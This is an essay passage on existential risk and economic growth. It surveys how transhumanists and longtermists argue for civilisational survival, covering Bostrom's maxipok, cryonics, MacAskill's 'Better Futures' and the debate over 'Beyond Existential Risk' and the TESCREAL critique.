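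The 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and could easily be high. A passage quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that growth can be too fast for safety if the danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, but that the safest rate is still above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk.

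A reader in another discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, objected that stagnation might be better if the risk is low now and would become very high before it fell. Which is better can depend on the time horizon. Suppose that a stagnant society faces a 0.01 per cent risk of destruction each year, while continued technological progress brings fifty years of 5 per cent annual risk followed by lasting safety. Only about 8 per cent of civilisations would survive those fifty years. An agent who cares about the next thousand years should choose stagnation, which gives her about 950 years on average, compared with fewer than 100 if progress continues. An agent who cares about the next billion years should choose progress at some point, because an 8 per cent chance of a billion years gives her an average of about 80 million, compared with about 10,000 under stagnation.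 But she should wait as long as each year of research raises the chance of surviving the dangerous period by more than 0.01 per cent, the proportion of her chances that she loses by waiting a year.

The assumption of sensible policy is the easiest to doubt. Another participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that governments fund dangerous technology because they fear conquest, and that they will keep fearing it however rich they become. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also allows that a lack of coordination could prevent the danger from falling. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Thornley's view that governments now spend far too little on safety, and accept that bad enough policy could reverse their own result.

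They also give an example in which safeguards improve with time rather than with technology. Treaties might work this way, if diplomats need decades to build trust however fast technology advances. If technology grows slowly enough, the safeguards keep up and civilisation has some chance of lasting, but if it grows faster, they fall behind and that chance drops to zero.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws a different lesson from the idea that safety is a luxury. If richer societies will rightly care more about safety, that is a reason to take safety more seriously now when deciding how much to accelerate growth.

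Much of this dispute assumes that all technologies speed up or slow down together. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* replies to Bostrom's urn that some inventions protect against others, so the danger may depend on the order in which people discover them. Engineered viruses would be less dangerous if people could already produce a vaccine within days when they learned to engineer them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that promoting vaccines while discouraging the tools for making pathogens may improve safety more than speeding up or slowing down everything. Ord suggests that the best things to advance might be morality and institutions, and that it might even be right to delay some technology.

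### When to favour speed, safety or both

Suppose that a patient agent expects a dangerous new technology to lead to a long, safe future, and can delay it while others work on making it safer. Another year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of getting through by a larger fraction than

*h* + *r* + 1/*T*,

where *h* is the yearly danger of waiting, *r* is her pure time preference and *T* is the number of years at stake. For a patient agent with a billion years at stake, only *h* matters much. If *h* is 0.1 per cent and a year of research would raise the chance of getting through from 80 to 80.4 per cent, the improvement is half a per cent and she should wait. If *h* were 1 per cent she should go ahead, as she should if she discounted the future at 3 per cent.

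Faster technological progress is the better choice when most of the danger comes from existing technology, new knowledge or wealth would remove it, and people can do little about it directly. Safety should take priority when most of the danger will come from future inventions, and research or treaties can reduce it in the meantime. An agent who doesn't know where the danger lies should usually prefer safety measures to general acceleration, because vaccines and arms control help in both cases, while faster growth could make things worse if new inventions are the problem.

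An agent can favour both progress and survival when she can choose which technologies advance. The woman who wants every cancer to be curable can pay for cancer research and also support strict limits on experiments that make viruses deadlier. The founder's library doesn't need new cures, but she has just as much reason to support the limits.

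## How have transhumanists and longtermists used the argument?

Transhumanists need civilisation to survive and make progress, because they hope to use technologies that nobody has invented yet. Longtermists also want civilisation to survive, but many of them have no settled view about what it should survive for.

### One aim and three conditions

Bostrom states the transhumanist version clearly in *Transhumanist Values*. He starts from the core value that people should have the opportunity to explore "posthuman" ways of living, which are open only to beings with far greater capacities than ours. Chimpanzees lack the brains to understand human philosophy or the subtleties of human relationships, and Bostrom suggests that we may be just as unable to imagine some of the best possible lives.

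He does not ask anyone to give up their present values. He borrows a theory from the philosopher David Lewis, on which something is a value for you if you would want to want it if you knew it perfectly and were thinking as clearly as possible. A woman born deaf might value music in this sense without ever having wished to hear it. In the same way, we could already value some posthuman experiences.

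Bostrom's essay names three conditions for realising the core value: global security, technological progress and wide access. Security comes first because nobody will ever explore posthuman life if humanity dies out or permanently loses its ability to develop. Bostrom therefore thinks that people must avoid an existential catastrophe "at any cost". This is the argument about the founder's library, with posthuman life in place of the library. Existential safety is a means to exploring posthuman life, so anyone who shares the core value has a reason to want safety, even if she places no final value on humanity's survival.

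Bostrom derives further values from these conditions. Security requires peace, international cooperation and strong measures against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and perhaps better surveillance to detect secret weapons programmes. He also argues that transhumanists have a reason to oppose racism and belligerent nationalism, because humanity may one day branch into very different kinds of being, who will need to care about each other. People with no wish to become posthuman, Quakers for example, could agree with most of this.

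Wide access means that everybody should have the opportunity, not just a small elite. Bostrom supports it partly for moral reasons, such as fairness and solidarity, and partly out of self-interest, since wide access makes it more likely that you and the people you love will benefit. He points out that 150,000 people die every day without having had the chance, and concludes that, other things being equal, humanity should move as quickly as possible. It would not be enough for new posthuman people to replace those who had died. He compares this to painlessly killing all six billion people then alive and replacing them with six billion similar ones, which would obviously be wrong.

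So the essay gives reasons for both safety and speed. At 150,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would deprive about 55 million people of their chance at posthuman life, or 0.9 per cent of six billion. If only people already alive counted, the delay would be worthwhile if it raised humanity's chance of getting through safely from 80 per cent to more than about 80.7. If avoiding catastrophe took absolute priority, a much smaller gain would be enough. Bostrom calls security the "most fundamental and nonnegotiable" requirement, which suggests that safety comes before speed. But he also says that society should explore posthuman life without "unacceptable" existential risks, which implies that some risks are acceptable, and he does not say how large they may be. In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, which considers only existing people, he reaches conclusions that allow much more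 risk than an absolute priority on safety would.

### A personal stake in the future

The idea that long lives would make people more careful with civilisation is older than Bostrom's essay. The engineer Eric Drexler discussed it in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which predicted molecule-sized machines that could repair cells and reverse ageing. In a chapter called "Long Life in an Open World", he observes that people plan their lives and institutions on the assumption that every adult now living will be dead within decades. He thinks this assumption encourages them to pursue fleeting pleasures and overlook the long-term benefits of cooperation. In his view, people who expected to see the future would care more about it, which would improve humanity's chances of survival.

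Drexler quotes the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who thought that a person's interests would clash less with society's if he lived for five hundred or a thousand years, because he could enjoy the results of his sacrifices. Drexler also cites the *Iliad*, in which the warrior Sarpedon tells a friend that he would not be fighting in the front rank if the two of them could escape old age and death. People who could escape both might be less willing to fight small wars that could grow into nuclear ones. They might also be less willing to resist a tyrant, though Drexler adds that they would have many more years of oppression to fear.

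Drexler presents this as a hope more than a proof, and says that human conflicts are too deep for any simple change to uproot. The studies of Huntington's disease and of saving at the end of the Cold War partly support it, but only for investments that mainly benefit the investor. Drexler also thought that the technology he expected to lengthen life was more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

Cryonics gives some people a stake in the future even if medicine advances too slowly to save them. Story sets out the standard argument for it in *Cryonics*. At worst, the procedure fails and you are no worse off than if you had refused it, and at best you wake up to a second life. In game theory, this makes signing up "weakly dominant", meaning never worse than refusing and sometimes better. The argument leaves out the fees and the possibility of waking in a world so bad that death would have been preferable.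 Bostrom makes the more modest claim that cryonics is unlikely to work but has better odds than burial or cremation.

A cryonics patient is in much the same position as the library's founder, because he cannot top up his own liquid nitrogen, invent the treatment that would revive him or persuade a doctor to use it. Drexler thought the cost of cryonics reasonable and the technical odds excellent. He thought most of the uncertainty was about whether humanity would survive, develop the technology and choose to revive people. The patient therefore needs civilisation to survive, keep its medical knowledge and take an interest in strangers from the twenty-first century.

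Sauchelli (2024), in *Life-Suspending Technologies, Cryonics, and Catastrophic Risks*, argues that this dependence could be good for future generations. Powerful people today often care too little about those who will live later, which Sauchelli calls "generational egoism" and regards as a factor in existential risk. Life-suspending technology would give later people some power over their predecessors, because they could decide whether to revive them.

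This might supply a motive that Drexler's argument lacks. A selfish woman who expects to live for centuries still gains almost nothing from donating to pandemic defence, because one donation hardly changes the odds. But if people in 2200 revived only those who had treated the future well, she alone would get the reward for her donation. The scheme would require them to keep records for two centuries and to leave some patients frozen as a punishment, which a kind society might refuse to do. It also gives no motive to anyone who thinks cryonics will never work.

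Other transhumanist texts discuss personal death and human extinction together. An international group first drafted the Transhumanist Declaration in 1998, and a later version calls for urgent work on both reducing existential risks and preserving life and health. The entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, known for trying to stop himself ageing, leads a movement called "Don't Die" and has extended its slogan from individual health to not killing each other and not destroying the planet. *Nick Bostrom*, an Effective Altruism Forum introduction to Bostrom's work, lists ordinary death and the risk of extinction this century among humanity's biggest problems.

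A slogan that groups individual death with human extinction makes sense as long as the same action helps prevent both, as a vaccine does. But someone who mainly fears ageing has a reason to hurry a dangerous technology that might cure it, while someone who mainly fears extinction has a reason to wait, and the slogan doesn't settle which of them is right.

### Surviving to find out what matters

Longtermists usually leave their own lives out of the argument. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom proposes that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids an existential catastrophe. He calls this rule "maxipok".

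One of his arguments starts from the possibility that we are badly confused about what is ultimately valuable. If we are, it is very useful to preserve, and if possible improve, humanity's ability to recognise value and steer towards it. He concludes that the best way to make a valuable future more likely may be to ensure that there are future people with great powers and the wisdom to use them well.

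In the earlier example, someone torn between art and friendship had a stronger reason to protect civilisation than someone who had made up her mind. Similarly, a person who thinks that only one of four values is real, and that art and the other three are equally likely to be it, should give a donation to artists a quarter of the weight that a convinced art lover would. She can give civilisation's survival full weight if all four values depend on it. Bostrom adds that if civilisation survives, somebody could find out which value is real. If later people would otherwise divide their efforts equally between the four, this discovery would let them achieve four times as much of the one that matters.

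This reason applies only if the surviving society can still learn and change course. A permanent regime that banned philosophy might keep everyone fed and healthy, but it would destroy most of what Bostrom wants to preserve. The argument also has less force for people who feel sure of their values. Someone who thinks God has already revealed how people should live may want civilisation to survive, but not so that it can reconsider the question.

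Ord bases a plan on the same idea in *The Precipice* (2020). He suggests that humanity should first make itself safe, then undertake a "long reflection" on what kind of future would be best, and only then try to achieve it. People would avoid irreversible decisions until they had thought for long enough. A patient agent would lose very little by waiting, even for a thousand years.

Someone who hopes to enjoy that future in person cannot wait a thousand years for it, unless doctors learn to prevent ageing in the meantime. The main practical difference between the two uses of the argument is therefore how much delay they allow. A transhumanist who wants a posthuman life for herself, or for people already alive, loses something irreplaceable with every decade of delay, while a longtermist who gives equal weight to people born later can accept centuries of delay for a small gain in safety.

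The difference is sometimes less sharp. Bostrom's transhumanism also rests partly on uncertainty, since the point of exploring posthuman life is to discover values that we cannot yet appreciate. Nor does it depend entirely on one's own survival. He admits that a posthuman might differ from you so much that she would no longer be you, but replies that people can care about things other than their own survival. He adds that we might want future people to be posthuman because their lives would be better.

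### A case that leaves extinction aside

Many people reject the longtermist argument because they doubt that creating huge numbers of extra people is important. In *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*, Beckstead tries to avoid this dispute by considering how well future people live instead of how many there are.

He begins with Parfit's example of a community that can either conserve certain resources or use them up. Using them up makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries afterwards. The choice also changes which couples meet and when they have children, so the people who suffer the shortage would never have existed if the community had conserved. On a person-affecting view, the community therefore seems to have harmed nobody. Yet it seems clear that the community should have conserved the resources.

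Beckstead then adds the Principle of Scale. Roughly, other things being equal, improving the lives of *N* people is *N* times better than improving one person's life, so conservation that affects 100 times as many people matters 100 times as much. If the future may contain an enormous number of people, and we can improve their lives even slightly, the total improvement outweighs anything that affects only the present. Beckstead says the assumptions about how many people there may be and whether we can help them are the most questionable part of the argument.

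He also says that it is not an argument for preventing extinction. The principle compares better lives with worse ones and doesn't address whether there should be any lives. A woman who wants only that anyone alive in the year 3000 should live well has a long time horizon, but her wish would not be frustrated if nobody were alive then. Antinatalists and people who care only about reducing suffering can therefore accept Beckstead's argument, as Brian Tomasik pointed out in a comment on the post. They could support better institutions for the distant future without trying to ensure that anyone will be alive to benefit from them.

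One reader objected that many theories of population ethics reject the principle, and that our reasons for trusting it when hundreds of lives are at stake may not apply to trillions. Beckstead replied that he was extending a rule that works well in ordinary cases. The reader answered that such an extension deserves little weight if we know why the rule works in those cases and can see that the explanation no longer holds. The reader also suggested that the principle might hold for people living at the same time but not across different times. An agent with pure time preference would agree, because she gives a better life in the year 3000 much less weight than one today.

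### How much does survival secure?

The research organisation Forethought has published a more direct challenge to putting survival first. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) distinguishes "Surviving", the chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe this century that would make the future almost worthless, from "Flourishing", how good the future will be if humanity survives. He thinks humanity has a better than 80 per cent chance of surviving but should then expect less than 10 per cent of the value of the best future it could feasibly achieve.

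Take those figures as exactly 80 and 10. The future is then worth, on average,

0.8 × 10% = 8%

of the best feasible one. Removing the entire 20 per cent risk would raise this to 10 per cent. But so would leaving the risk alone and raising the value of a surviving civilisation from 10 to 12.5 per cent, because 0.8 × 12.5% is also 10%. A modest improvement in what people do with the future would be worth as much as certain survival.

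The founder's choice between the asteroid survey and the sprinklers had the same form. The survey made civilisation a little more likely to last, while the sprinklers made her library more likely to survive if civilisation did. MacAskill applies this comparison to everything of value.

If *S* is the chance of survival and *F* is the share of possible value that survivors achieve, removing all the risk adds (1 − *S*) × *F*, and making the surviving future perfect adds *S* × (1 − *F*). The two gains are equal when *S* = *F*. The first two rows of the table use figures from MacAskill, and the others show what happens if survivors do better than he expects.

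| Chance of survival | Share of possible value if humanity survives | Gain from removing all the risk | Gain from a perfect future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90 points |
| 80% | 50% | 10 points | 40 points |
| 80% | 80% | 16 points | 16 points |
| 80% | 95% | 19 points | 4 points |

Survival is a larger problem than improving the futures of civilisations that survive if those civilisations nearly always turn out close to the best possible, and a smaller one if they waste most of their opportunities.

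MacAskill credits Philip Trammell with a further reason to favour flourishing. A world that survives only because somebody rescued it is more likely than others to be badly organised or fragile, so the future a rescue secures may be worse than average. Suppose it achieves 5 per cent of what is possible instead of 10. Removing the 20 per cent risk then adds one percentage point instead of two, and raising the value of the other surviving futures from 10 to 11.25 per cent would do as much good.

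None of this shows that anyone can make the future 2.5 points better. People know how to stockpile protective equipment and reduce nuclear arsenals, but it is much less clear how to make a civilisation wiser in a thousand years' time. MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that work on survival and work on flourishing are roughly equally important. He thinks work on flourishing has one advantage: few people do it. Most people have selfish reasons to avoid dying in a catastrophe, but hardly anyone will miss a wonderful future they never imagined.

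### Are most futures either very good or nearly worthless?

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) use a hypothetical case called Strong World Government to show that following maxipok can lead to bad choices. In this case, terrorists have weapons that could kill everyone, and there is a 1 per cent chance that they will use them to do so this century. A world government could eliminate the risk, but it would permanently increase authoritarian control and make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, the status quo is worth 99 on average and the world government 95. Someone following maxipok would choose the world government because it maximises the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

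MacAskill and Assadi separate the effect of any action into two parts:

change in value = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀),

where *P* is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, *K* is the value of the future if humanity avoids one, and the numbers 0 and 1 stand for before and after the action. Here the first part is a gain of 1 and the second a loss of 5. Maxipok counts only the first part. That would do little harm if the second part were always small, as it would be if every possible future were either close to the best or close to worthless and nothing we did could produce anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption "Dichotomy" and consider three defences of it.

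One view is that any decent society will eventually reach the best form. But an immortal dictator might prevent this, because he might learn what was good and not care, or even avoid moral arguments in case they changed his mind.

Another defence of maxipok is that value has a ceiling. If a hundred billion free, peaceful and wonderfully happy people lived on an unspoilt Earth, few people would risk near-certain extinction for a tiny chance of something better, which suggests that such a world is already close to the best possible. If so, survival might bring us near the ceiling fairly easily. MacAskill and Assadi reply that badness does not seem to have a similar limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. A hell spread across the roughly 10²² star systems that people could reach would outweigh any good that the ceiling allowed. On this view, a minuscule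 chance of such a hell could make survival bad on average, whereas maxipok requires it to be good.

The remaining defence is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than almost any other likely use, so a civilisation devoted to anything else would be nearly worthless by comparison. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. But our sense of brightness or loudness grows much more slowly than the light or sound itself, and pleasure may behave in the same way. MacAskill and Assadi leave the question open, but argue that even if the best use is far better than the rest, different groups may divide the stars among themselves. If a quarter of the stars went to people who pursued what was best, the future would have about a quarter of its possible value. Persuading a few more people to pursue what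 is best before the division could then improve the future without preventing any catastrophe.

The improvement also has to last. MacAskill and Assadi think that "lock-in", in which civilisation enters a state it will almost certainly never leave, is at least as likely this century as extinction. Advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because it can store copies of itself and check that its goals have not changed. Star systems may also be so easy to defend that whoever settles them first will keep them. Tarsney, by contrast, expects reforms of institutions and values to fade faster than the effects of preventing extinction. This fits the past better, since few political arrangements have lasted a thousand years, but he could be wrong if technology made such arrangements permanent.

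### Replies to the challenge

A discussion of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Against Maxipok*, contains several good objections. One commenter points out that Bostrom called maxipok a rule of thumb at best. A rule of thumb isn't refuted by a case where it gives the wrong answer. It should be judged by whether people who followed it would do better than people who followed some other rule, and the commenter thinks that MacAskill and Assadi have not shown what that other rule should be.

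The same commenter suggests a weaker form of Dichotomy. Most things that could permanently move humanity away from the best futures may leave it with less than a tenth of the value it would otherwise have had. If so, they would count as existential catastrophes, and people following maxipok would already try to prevent them. The two sides would oppose the same permanent dictatorships and disagree only about smaller losses, such as the 5 per cent in the world government example. Nobody knows how common such smaller losses are.

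Another commenter argues that dividing space among very many groups could make survival more important. If there are thousands of independent societies, their good and bad choices will average out, and no one today will be able to change the average much. But people could still affect whether humanity survives long enough to divide space. The argument for shaping the future fits better with a division among a few large powers, whose values somebody might influence beforehand.

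In the most damaging reply, a commenter observes that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do anything that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. The argument from a long time horizon is useful because it gives people with opposed goals a common interest. They can all support an asteroid survey, for example, but would be alarmed if their opponents were planning the next million years. Much of that common interest disappears when the goal moves from survival to flourishing.

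MacAskill's partial answer is to aim for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they are. He does not want anyone to commit humanity to a particular utopia now, because we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like. Viatopia would probably have very low existential risk, room for many moral views and careful ways of making major decisions. Ord's long reflection is one possible form of it. The monk and the miser could both accept such a state if neither expected to win an outright contest. Someone confident of winning might prefer to have the contest at once, so everyone else has a good reason to keep power widely spread.

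Some of the proposals in *Beyond Existential Risk* would suit both transhumanists and longtermists because, like civilisation's survival, they keep many goals achievable without favouring any one. Countries could write expiry dates into treaties about space or the rights of digital minds, so that later generations would have to renew them. They could also temporarily ban claims to territory beyond the Earth, although a country that expected to reach the stars first would be worse off under the ban.

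### Is longtermism transhumanism in disguise?

Critics also complain that longtermists present transhumanist aims as a neutral concern for safety. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group transhumanism and longtermism with five related movements under the acronym TESCREAL. They trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that people building advanced AI use the language of safety and benefiting humanity to avoid accountability.

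Transhumanism and longtermism have personal connections. Bostrom wrote a leading statement of transhumanist values and also developed the idea of existential risk. According to the EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*, Drexler was later a senior research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed. A forum summary of *More Everything Forever*, a book critical of both movements, describes their links to politics and think tanks, ending with a 2023 statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. The futurist Ray Kurzweil signed it, as did Bostrom, MacAskill and Ord, which suggests that some transhumanists fear extinction. Bill Gates and Peter Singer also signed, so the fear does not appear to be limited to transhumanists.

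The usual answer is that an argument does not depend on the aims of the people who make it. The founder who wants a library to last a thousand years would have just as good a reason to prevent a nuclear war if no transhumanist had ever lived. Anyone can test a recommendation by setting aside the transhumanist aims and seeing whether a reason for it remains. Preventing pandemics easily passes this test, but settling other galaxies passes only if some other aim requires it, such as creating as many happy lives as possible.

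But this answer works less well for existential risk as a whole than for extinction. Bostrom's definition covers any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and deciding what counts as such a loss requires some view of what that potential is. A transhumanist would think that a healthy, peaceful world that permanently gave up enhancement had lost nearly everything, while many other people would think it had lost very little. If a longtermist asks governments to reduce "existential risk" and includes that peaceful world among the dangers, the critics are right that she is presenting a disputed ideal as a matter of safety. She could avoid the problem by saying which disasters she means.

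The charge of eugenics is harder to settle by looking at the argument. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom cites the eugenics movement as a reason to be wary of collective decisions about modifying people, and says individuals should choose for themselves whether to use enhancement. That separates his view from compulsory eugenics, but it doesn't answer those who fear that many private choices could add up to contempt for disabled people, or that only the rich could choose, though he does insist on wide access.

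Transhumanist and longtermist arguments can support opposite conclusions about speed, which suggests that longtermism is not just transhumanism under another name. In his 2003 case for wide access, Bostrom urges haste for the sake of people now dying, but in his impersonal argument of the same year he accepts millions of years of delay in exchange for one percentage point of safety. A person who mainly wanted to become posthuman herself would have good reason to reject the second argument.
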